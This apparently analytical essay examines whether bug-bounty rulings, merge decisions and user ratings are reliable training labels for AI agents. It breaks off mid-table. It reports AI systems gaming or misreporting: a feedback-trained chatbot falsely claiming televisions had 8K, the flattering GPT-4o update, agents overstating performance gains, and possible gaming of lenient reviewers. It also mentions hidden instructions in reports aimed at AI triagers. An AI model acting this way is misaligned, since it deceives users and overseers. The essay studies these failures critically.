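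Neither company reports a controlled comparison. Waisman doesn't give false-positive rates from before and after the bounty work. The reduction in crashes that Willis reports could come from ordinary debugging, which doesn't require knowing whether a security finding was valid. A proper test would improve one copy of an agent using clients' rulings and another using only validators' verdicts, then compare them on new targets with the same reviewers. XBOW and HackerOne probably have the data for this, but their posts support only the claim that people who built these systems found live targets useful.

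Singh and Prins (2026) state in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company does not use confidential customer or researcher data to train or otherwise improve language models, and that it holds Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which process data for it, to the same rule. Yet *Beyond the Noise* describes the triage system as one that "learns from the submissions it processes". These statements can both be true if the learning happens in the checks and instructions around the model, which fits Willis's examples, such as coverage gaps and failure modes. Under the stated policy, the platform with the largest store of rulings does not use confidential ones as a training reward for its language models.

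### How consistently reviewers rule

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 reports that HackerOne's clients and researchers had made public. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The study tested whether language models could reproduce these decisions from the report text. GPT-5 recognized 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones.

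Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% that accepting every report would have scored. The table converts the published rates into *J*, the rate at which a judge accepts valid reports minus the rate at which it accepts invalid ones. The lower four rows cover only reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection.

| Judge | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports accepted | *J* |
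|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 72% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 56% | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on past rulings | 96% | 57% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, information disclosure only | 87% | 71% | 0.17 |
| The same with the client's list of permitted targets | 77% | 67% | 0.10 |
| The same with similar past rulings | 89% | 14% | 0.75 |
| The same with both | 79% | 14% | 0.65 |

Past rulings helped far more than anything else. For each new report, the system retrieved up to three similar old ones and gave GPT-5 their text, along with the type of reason any invalid ones were rejected. Some of the gain may come from near-copies. In one example, the system retrieved the report that the new one cited. Human triagers also rely on precedent, so using it here is fair, but it may not help with a new kind of flaw.

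GPT-5's poor result also partly reflects the labels. The study counted informative reports as invalid, so a model that recognized a real weakness was marked wrong if the client didn't want to act on it. In one case, the report correctly showed that a website revealed its file paths, but the reviewer closed it because the site was outside the programme's scope.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for inconsistency among the human reviewers. They found 259 pairs of reports that described nearly the same flaw but received different rulings. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better ruling in 155 pairs (60%), and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. Excluding those ties, the higher-reputation reporter got the better ruling 70% of the time.

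The researchers interpret this as leniency toward trusted reporters and cite a second test as support. Among reports their RoBERTa model rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation reporters and 31% of those from low-reputation reporters.

But this gap is roughly what we would expect without favouritism. The study's error rates imply that reviewers accepted about 93% of all reports from the high-reputation group and 79% from the other. If the model makes mistakes equally often in both groups, more of its rejections will be good reports in the group that submits more of them. With those two acceptance rates and the average of the model's error rates, the expected figures are about 60% and 30%, almost exactly what the study found. The test can't show why the groups' acceptance rates differ. High-reputation researchers may write better reports, or reviewers may trust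 them more.

Reputation is also a sum of past rulings. If Zheng and colleagues took it from profiles at the time of data collection, a reporter's score already includes the points from the report under study and from everything that came later. Similar reports can also deserve different rulings. The study gives the example of two reports about clickjacking, in which an attacker hides a page under a decoy so that visitors click on something they can't see. Palo Alto Software accepted the report about its web application. Kubernetes, an open-source project, closed the one about its public website as informative because no click there could change anything sensitive. The accepted reporter had a reputation of 8,342 and the other had 44, but the reviewer's reason for closing the second report is sensible.

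Some evidence suggests that a report's author affects the ruling, but there is no good estimate of how much. Even a small effect would matter to a developer, because an agent's acceptance rate could rise as its account gains reputation, without any improvement in its work. The developer could test for this by submitting comparable findings from a new account, if the platform allowed it.

All of these figures come from public reports, 86% of which were valid. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) puts the proportion for the whole platform at about 25%. If GPT-5's error rates as a judge in the study carried over to a stream in which a quarter of reports are valid, only 30% of the reports it accepted would be valid, hardly better than accepting all of them. The rates may well not carry over, because companies and researchers choose which reports to publish, and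 the invalid reports they publish are probably not typical of invalid reports in general.

### The flood of reports in 2026

Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, counted 46,947 submissions in March 2026, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. A HackerOne press release in June put the yearly increase at 92%. Rice attributes the growth mainly to human researchers who use AI to test more targets. Rice also argues that the reports haven't become worse, because the valid share held at about 25% and the share of valid findings rated high or critical rose from 26–28% to 32%. However, HackerOne's AI took over more of the initial sorting and validation as submissions grew, which weakens this argument because reports weren't judged in the same way throughout.

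Repairs grew by only 19%. If confirmed findings rose by 76%, repairs per confirmed finding fell by about a third. An unchanged agent would have seemed to get much worse to a developer who counted only resolved reports.

Limited repair capacity also led HackerOne to pause new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people who found flaws in widely used open-source software, but only after the maintainers had fixed and published them. HackerOne (2026) announced that the pause began on 27 March because AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them. It did not cite junk reports as a reason.

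The mix can change quickly, as it did for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the project ended its bug bounty on 1 February because of worthless AI-written reports. It returned to HackerOne in March, after which junk was no longer a problem, although almost every report still used AI. According to a summary of the post, reviewers again confirmed about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities. In May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

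Many of curl's other reports described a real bug that the project didn't consider a security problem. On daniel.haxx.se (2026), Stenberg put that share at about 43% earlier in the year. One batch of 45 findings contained 36 such bugs and only five vulnerabilities. He also noted that the project had raised its requirements somewhat, so an identical report could have counted as a vulnerability in 2025 and a plain bug in 2026. Stenberg also writes that since 26 October, curl has wanted reports of low and medium severity filed as public issues on GitHub, with only the serious ones kept private on HackerOne, so an agent's HackerOne record for curl will now mostly lack its valid reports of low and medium severity.

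GitHub changed its own labels too. It now requires a working demonstration of harm and closes reports in the categories it lists as ineligible as "not applicable", in which case the reporter normally loses five points. For reports that lead to small improvements but show no significant risk, it sends merchandise where it might once have paid a bounty. It says many of the reports it rejects are technically accurate but mistaken about who is responsible, such as those in which a user chooses to download and run a malicious project. In July, GitHub (2026) added a minimum Signal score for its public programme, though researchers below the minimum get up to four initial submissions. GitHub also created an invitation-only tier that pays up to four times as much for findings of the same severity.

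These limits reduce coverage. A new agent with four submissions can get at most four labels from that programme before it has a track record, and its developer will use those submissions on the safest findings. Even if judged perfectly, four hand-picked reports provide little information about an agent.

Apple, which takes reports directly, limited how many new ones a researcher may have open at once. It confirmed the limit in a statement to the *Financial Times*, reproduced by 9to5Mac, and said researchers can easily request a higher one. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario, a start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. One could let an attacker take unrestricted control of a Mac, but Bynario had reached its limit and couldn't report it, so what may have been the agent's best result initially had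 no label. Apple contacted Bynario after the newspaper's enquiries.

Companies that limit submissions have an understandable reason, since ruling out invalid reports takes engineers a lot of time. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) explains that Bugcrowd, which he founded, and many other platforms designed their queues never to reject a real vulnerability, so a skilled person reviewed every plausible report. That worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare. According to a talk he cites, Microsoft receives around 10,000 reports a month, an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, and the share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. Even at 24%, engineers spend at least 2,400 hours a month on such reports, which is full-time work for about 15 people. Ellis still considers limits on submissions a temporary measure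 at best, because a vulnerability is a risk no matter who reports it.

Duplicates are also likely to increase. The maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland receives 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually another three to five duplicates. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that researchers who use the same leading models share the same blind spots. As HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague has a commercial interest in the value of human researchers. But if the argument is right, those researchers should also tend to find the same flaws, and the share of an agent's reports that are duplicates will depend on how many similar agents searched the same system around the same time.

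### AI systems that judge the reports

The search and security software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the triage agent it built with Anthropic's Claude. The agent receives only reports that HackerOne's AI has already passed. It works through eight steps, which include checking who could realistically carry out the attack and whether that person already has equivalent access. A separate review then scores the flaw before reading the first analysis. If the agent recommends a test, the system rebuilds the affected software on a temporary machine and tries the reported attack. Triaging a typical report costs about $2, and a human engineer makes the final decision.

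Elastic's agent agreed with past human rulings on 85% of 764 reports. The company had adjusted the agent's rules using its full history of about 3,300 reports, which apparently includes those 764, so this isn't a clean test on new cases. Elastic says performance on new reports is what matters, and it is still collecting that data.

Agreement of 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because most reports are invalid. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of changes to Elastic's agent raised its accuracy from 75% to 84% and the share of accepted reports that were valid from 52% to 68%. The agent rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If it rejected the same proportion of the sample, rejecting every report would have been right about 73% of the time, and the agent's *J* would be about 0.63, far better than GPT-5's 0.19 in the study of public reports. Elastic credits the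 improvement mostly to its record of how often it had accepted each category of flaw. Past rulings were also valuable in that study.

The biggest source of error was the way researchers framed their reports. In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the agent adopted the report's language without checking it. If a researcher called a finding critical, the agent tended to start from that rating. Elastic notes that human analysts have the same weakness. This is a serious defect for anyone training an agent on the rulings, because the easiest way to improve the score may be to write more alarming reports. In the extreme case, a report can contain hidden instructions to the AI that reads it. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system and requires human approval for any resulting action outside the company.

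A subtler problem arises when the judge resembles the agent. Anthropic's *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* confirms that HackerOne's AI system also uses Claude. If a researcher's agent runs on Claude too, its report to Elastic may pass through two Claude-based judges before an engineer reads it.

Suppose the agent submits 100 findings that it wrongly believes to be real. An independent judge that accepts 10% of false findings passes 10 of them. If the judge instead shares the agent's misunderstanding in 40 of the 100 cases, it passes those 40 and 10% of the other 60, or 46 in total. The same judge may still err only 10% of the time on reports from people and unrelated models, so its average error rate does not reveal the problem. Training then makes the problem worse because it favours the findings on which the two agree. Asadolahi and colleagues found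 the same dependence when agents graded their own memories. Neither Elastic nor HackerOne reports how often its judge's mistakes coincide with those of the agents that write the reports.

Wrong acceptances also get more scrutiny than wrong rejections. If an AI judge passes a false finding, an analyst or the client's engineer will probably catch it later. If HackerOne's agent closes a real finding as not applicable, nobody may review it again, and the researcher's agent receives −5 for correct work. Singh and Prins write that, by default, the company's agents cannot pay a bounty without human oversight, but *How Hai Triage Works* says they can close a report without it when they are confident. This reverses the old priority Ellis describes, which put avoiding wrong rejections above almost everything else. Where a person makes the final decision after reading the AI's analysis, as at Elastic,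 that decision is no longer fully independent of the AI. Future agreement between the two could rise because engineers defer to the analysis.

Running the attack restores some of the lost independence, since the result depends on how the software behaves rather than on a model's prediction. At Elastic, about 40% of the reports that pass analysis reach this stage, and about half of those attacks succeed. The failures often involve an old version of the product, or behaviour that the company intended.

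Apple has planted flags in its operating systems, like those used in capture-the-flag security exercises. A researcher who captures one has objective proof of access, and Apple pays as soon as an engineer confirms the report, without waiting for a fix. If someone repeatedly sends ineligible reports, including unvalidated AI findings, Apple may stop processing their reports for 180 days, but it still accepts any that include a captured flag.

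Flags exist only for some types of flaw, and other evidence from running software has limits too. Interviewed in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague gives the example of a refund process that customers can abuse. A program can show that the refund went through, but someone who knows the business has to decide whether it should have.

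## Maintainers' decisions to merge code

Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 alone, according to company figures in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). That was more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March, and GitHub counted only the agents it could detect. By comparison, XBOW's agent submitted about 1,060 security reports. Whenever a maintainer merges or closes a public pull request, the agent's developer can collect an outcome label for free.

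The merge falls in the middle of a chain of labels for a code change:

| Label | Who or what decides | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it has finished | The agent | At once |
| The tests pass | A test suite | Seconds or minutes later |
| A maintainer merges the change | Someone with permission to merge, sometimes the person who ran the agent | Often within hours |
| The merged code needs no repair | Later contributors | Weeks or months later |
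| The firm finishes more work | The firm's project records | Months later |

The later labels are closer to what a developer wants, but they are harder to trace to a single attempt.

### Patches that pass the tests but not review

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed automatic tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a patch succeeds. Four active maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The agents ran on five models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

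To estimate how often maintainers reject good patches, METR also showed them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge an agent's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they would accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

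After this adjustment, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was on average about 24 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests, compared with about 35 points before it. The maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

METR's adjustment is the correction for a noisy judge with *a* set to 68% and *b* set to zero, which assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an observed rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, and METR's figure of 50% would be too high. If some reviewers recognized the old human patches and accepted them for that reason, METR's figure would be too low. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

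The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of what a program does can't detect verbose code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and, in the maintainers' view, didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

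METR does not conclude that these agents were unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems.

The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly, and none of them would have to maintain the code they accepted. They worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

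The 24-point gap may differ for newer agents. Among the five models, test results improved about 10 points a year faster than merge decisions, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The difference shrank to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

### Tests that fail correct patches

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To test this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found valid work for only one issue. Other benchmarks have stricter tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to make longer and more realistic changes than SWE-bench Verified does.

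An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny.

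Some of the tests are too strict, which lowers *a*. They come from the pull request that originally made the change, and its author wrote them to check one particular solution. Such a test might require a function name that the task description never mentions, and so fail a correct patch that uses another name. Other tests are too weak and let incomplete work pass, which raises *b*. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

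The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of the passes on broken tasks were probably incomplete fixes, and in others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement.

### Merge rates in real projects

Maintainers' decisions to merge code have consequences for the maintainers themselves, but they also depend on much more than the code. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests meant to make software faster or reduce its use of resources. The study compared 1,130 pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people from the same pool of popular projects, with equal numbers from each week between December 2024 and June 2026. Maintainers had merged 54.4% of the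 agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the human ones.

Requests that were still open when the researchers collected the data count as unmerged. The two groups were matched by week and so had equally long to get a decision, which means the open requests probably don't explain much of the gap. The agents also offered evidence for their changes about as often as people did (82.3% and 80.6%), but their evidence was more often an argument from the code and less often a benchmark measurement. Maintainers merged the agents' successful requests sooner, after a median of 5 hours compared with 19 for people's.

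The 19-point gap could mean that the agents wrote worse code, but Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, point to another explanation based on who made the merge decisions. They compared 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests of all kinds that five projects received in the first half of 2025. Almost all the agent requests came from Devin, a commercial coding agent.

| | Agent requests | Human requests |
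|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among approved requests | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among unapproved requests | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Many of the human authors had permission to merge their own work, and often did so without waiting for approval. Devin submits pull requests from its own account and needs someone else to merge them. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, the 39-point gap disappeared. Comparing the overall merge rates would therefore mostly measure who is allowed to merge their own work.

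Even after adjustment for the project, the size of the change and the author's relationship to the project, agent requests had about a quarter of the odds of approval that human requests had. Reviewers may have found more faults in the agents' code, but the code does not explain at least one case. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a tool for building agents, because they duplicated text in a model's prompt. No person approved the request, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

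### Merges without an independent decision

Other coding agents submit their work from the account of the person who operates them. In the main part of their study, Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. Of the fixes that projects merged, the operator personally merged 81% of Codex's, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's. These merges are closer to a user's approval than to an outsider's judgment, because the person who asked for the work also accepted it.

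Of 306 such merges, 209 took place within an hour, and 97% of these quick merges had no written comment from any person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, took four minutes to merge a Codex fix that was supposed to cache calculated data. The new code checks the cache but never puts anything in it, so the program still repeats the calculation.

Projects accepted 73% of the fixes from Codex and from Claude Code, 50% from GitHub's Copilot and 30% from Devin. Copilot and Devin can't merge their own requests, so these figures are a poor guide to which agent writes better code. Self-merging doesn't fully explain the differences, because operators also usually merged Cursor's successful fixes, yet its acceptance rate was only 42%.

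Some reviews come from another AI system. In crewAI, 220 of the 283 agent pull requests had a review comment that was posted from a maintainer's account but labeled as written by a crew of AI agents. In 162 of those 220, it was the only comment not written by the pull request's author. A count of reviewed requests would treat these as human reviews. As with AI triage of security reports, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its mistakes.

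### Closures that don't judge the code

A closed pull request is no more reliable as a sign of failure. Qi and colleagues read the discussions of 480 rejected fixes and found no stated reason in 61% of them. Maintainers closed 37% within a day without commenting. In another 37 cases, Devin closed its own request with a standard message about inactivity, and most of those discussions contained no human comment. A training system that recorded them as failures would penalize the agent because maintainers hadn't responded.

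The reasons given for rejecting a patch were often specific to the project. Copilot wrote a cache of user names for GitButler, a version control tool, to avoid fetching the same name twice. The maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes because the project already had a general system for this. That was a good reason to reject the patch, and the agent could have learned from it. With only a "closed" label, the agent would not know whether the patch was faulty, badly designed or unnecessary.

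Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite an earlier study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent requests showed a clear failure by the agent. Many of the others may have had faults that nobody wrote down. They also cite a finding that 61.4% of agent requests had no recorded human review.

The best predictor of a merge that Qi and colleagues found was the project's record of merging other agent requests. Acceptance rose from 33% in projects that had merged few to 84% in those that had merged the most. The kind of performance problem made no detectable difference, and neither did the presence of tests (55% with changed tests, 58% without). Merged fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed. Projects that merge more agent requests may have operators who give agents clearer tasks, so the pattern doesn't prove that maintainers ignore the code.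 But an agent's merge rate can rise because its users moved to projects that merge more agent requests.

### Whether merged changes work

A speed improvement is easier to check than most changes, because anyone can run the old and new versions and time them. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged fixes, using three sizes of workload and 12 runs of each version. They counted a fix as successful if it made the program at least 5% faster on the largest workload and reached any figure the agent had claimed.

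Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded, and another three made the program faster but by less than claimed. The other nine brought no significant gain, and three of those made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a simple search with a faster method that missed some stored entries, which the project later had to repair. Another changed how a permission system handled inherited rights.

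The agents' own tests rarely helped distinguish good fixes from bad ones. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version already took only about 0.04 milliseconds.

Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. The claimed gain held up in six, partly held up in four and failed in 13. The researchers warn against comparing these with the merged fixes, which they chose for being easy to run and having tests, and measured more thoroughly. The results therefore shouldn't be used to calculate a *J* for maintainers, but they do show that some maintainers merged fixes that didn't work and rejected some that did. Only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes included a request for a measurement.

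### Repairs after the merge

Later repairs can reveal faults that a reviewer missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five agents and 5,044 from humans. They looked for fixes merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files, then used a language model to classify whether each fix repaired the earlier change. A researcher checked 60 of the repairs identified this way and confirmed 54.

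The direct comparison covers the 2,012 agent merges and 4,063 human merges from the same period that had a full 30 days of follow-up. Among agent merges, 3.68% had a verified repair, compared with 2.34% of human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified repair were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents therefore probably left more faults, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The study also doesn't count repairs made after the 30 days or only in other files.

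When code merged from an agent was later repaired, the same agent made 69.6% of the repairs. A developer who counts merges would therefore often credit an agent with two successes for doing one job badly and then fixing it.

Repairs are too rare to be an efficient label. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in the repair rate from 3.7% to 2.3%, a developer would need about 2,500 merges from each version of the agent and would then have to wait a month. Half of the repairs arrive in the first week, so the developer could wait less time but would need even more merges.

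The ranking of agents also depends on what researchers count. Codex had the highest rate of verified repairs, at 5.5% of merges, compared with 3.7% for Devin. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) instead counted reverts, which remove a change altogether, over 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's changes at about half the human rate and Devin's at about 1.3 times the human rate, so Codex did much better by this measure. The samples differ too, so neither ranking is secure.

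Other researchers count individual lines. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines after 180 days, although agent code didn't need more of every kind of maintenance. Code may stay unchanged because it is sound or because nobody uses it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that choices such as how long to follow the code make it unclear whether these studies have conflicting findings about agents or only measure the code differently.

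### More code without clearly more finished work

Even a merged change that needs no repair may contribute little to what a firm wants to finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that used Jellyfish, a service that analyses the work of engineering teams. Their data cover about 300 million events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't.

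After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues in Jira, a program in which firms track their tasks. An issue counts as resolved once the code for it is in use. The number rose slightly, but the rise wasn't statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The economists found no change in how long the average task should take an engineer, which suggests that larger tasks weren't hiding a real gain.

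The paper attributes the shortfall to code review, which took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, gives some of the figures. Review time rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests with requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although the requests didn't get larger.

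The agents may have produced worse drafts, but the reviewers may also have become stricter. Pipeline Mag cites a junior engineer whose firm began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after such code had caused outages. The only person allowed to approve changes on the engineer's project could look at the engineer's work about once a week. Under a rule like this, an agent that hadn't changed would get its labels later, and probably fewer of them would be favourable.

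The study ends in March 2026, before the latest agents, and the number of Jira issues is an imperfect measure of useful work. The article also cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 500,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 240% and the number of software releases by 30%. The gain in releases is substantial, though much smaller than the gain in code. Neither result can label a single attempt, because nobody can tell which pull request caused a firm to finish more or less work.

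### Training on merged code

Developers have trained models on merged code, which is different from training them on merge decisions. SWE-RL, a method from 2025, uses past pull requests. The model reads a description of a problem and writes a patch, and its reward depends on how closely the patch resembles the one the project merged. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, classifies this as a rule-based similarity reward that replaces running tests.

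Maintainers' past decisions only determine which patches serve as references, and no maintainer reviews the model's own patch. The reward is therefore quick and easy to compute for every attempt. But a correct patch scores poorly if it takes a different approach, and a near-copy scores well even if it contains a crucial mistake. The reference may also be wrong. If the faulty wavesurfer.js fix were the reference, a model that reproduced it exactly would get the highest reward, and one that added the missing line would get slightly less. The method doesn't use rejected pull requests, so the model gets no examples of what maintainers refuse.

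The survey describes five other systems for fixing software issues. SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss rely mainly on test results. R2E-Gym combines tests with models that judge a patch without running it, and Satori-SWE combines retrieved examples with learned preferences. The survey recommends running tests wherever a project has them and using similarity only as a supplement. None of the six systems rewards a model when a maintainer merges its work, but merge decisions can still have an indirect influence because the tests may come from merged pull requests, as they do in SWE-Bench Pro.

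One obstacle to using merge decisions as a reward is that reinforcement learning commonly compares several attempts at the same task, and a maintainer who needs one bug fixed will not review eight patches for it. With a single decision per task, the agent's developer needs another baseline, such as the project's usual merge rate for similar requests. Otherwise, merges in lenient and strict projects earn the same reward, and an agent that can choose its tasks may learn to prefer lenient projects and trivial changes. Acceptance inside a code editor, which Cursor uses for training, provides many more labels, but they come from the user who asked for the change.

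A developer could instead pay maintainers to review several anonymous patches for each issue, as METR did. This would remove the effects of self-merging, abandoned pull requests and the agent's reputation, but maintainers' tastes would still differ. It would also be expensive. A single training step on 256 tasks with eight attempts at each would need 2,048 reviews, about seven times as many as METR collected for agents' patches in its study.

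## User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Maintainers' reviews are expensive, but ChatGPT users rate its answers for free with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up is a completion proxy, because it usually records how the user feels about an answer before acting on it. In April 2025 OpenAI used such ratings as an extra reward when training an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

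### What OpenAI changed and why it went back

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

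OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

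OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, their ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post gives the weight of the new user-rating signal or compares the model with one trained without it, so the case doesn't show that ratings alone would have had this effect.

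Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

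The trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the trial and the reward both depended on how users reacted at the time. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will score well on both. The testers who felt uneasy provided less evidence, but they had a different task, which was to judge whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such problems even when it can't measure them well and the user trial looks good.

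### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate its manner immediately, but doesn't yet know whether the television will suit them. The rating therefore includes a prediction that the chatbot has just influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the predicted and actual benefit as two averages, where *U* is the benefit the user eventually gets.

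- *Foresight value*: the average of *U* over the states of the world that the user considers likely after the conversation.
- *Hindsight value*: the average of *U* over states drawn from a separate model of the world, which doesn't see the conversation.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better decision. The separate model may make mistakes, but what the chatbot tells the user can't cause them, so training doesn't favor misleading answers.

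Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of three products. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product or none, and compared pairs of conversations. It made the comparison either straight after the choice (immediate feedback) or after learning how the purchase had turned out (hindsight feedback). The researchers scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required, and otherwise as the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

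When the researchers trained a Llama 2 model on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit to the customer fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it, although none did. The version trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that none had it. With that training, both benefit and satisfaction rose.

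The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, half using a chatbot trained on one kind of feedback and half using a chatbot trained on the other. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then found out whether it met their requirement and chose whether to keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| Feedback used in training | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | Benefit score | Regret rate |
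|---|---|---|---|---|
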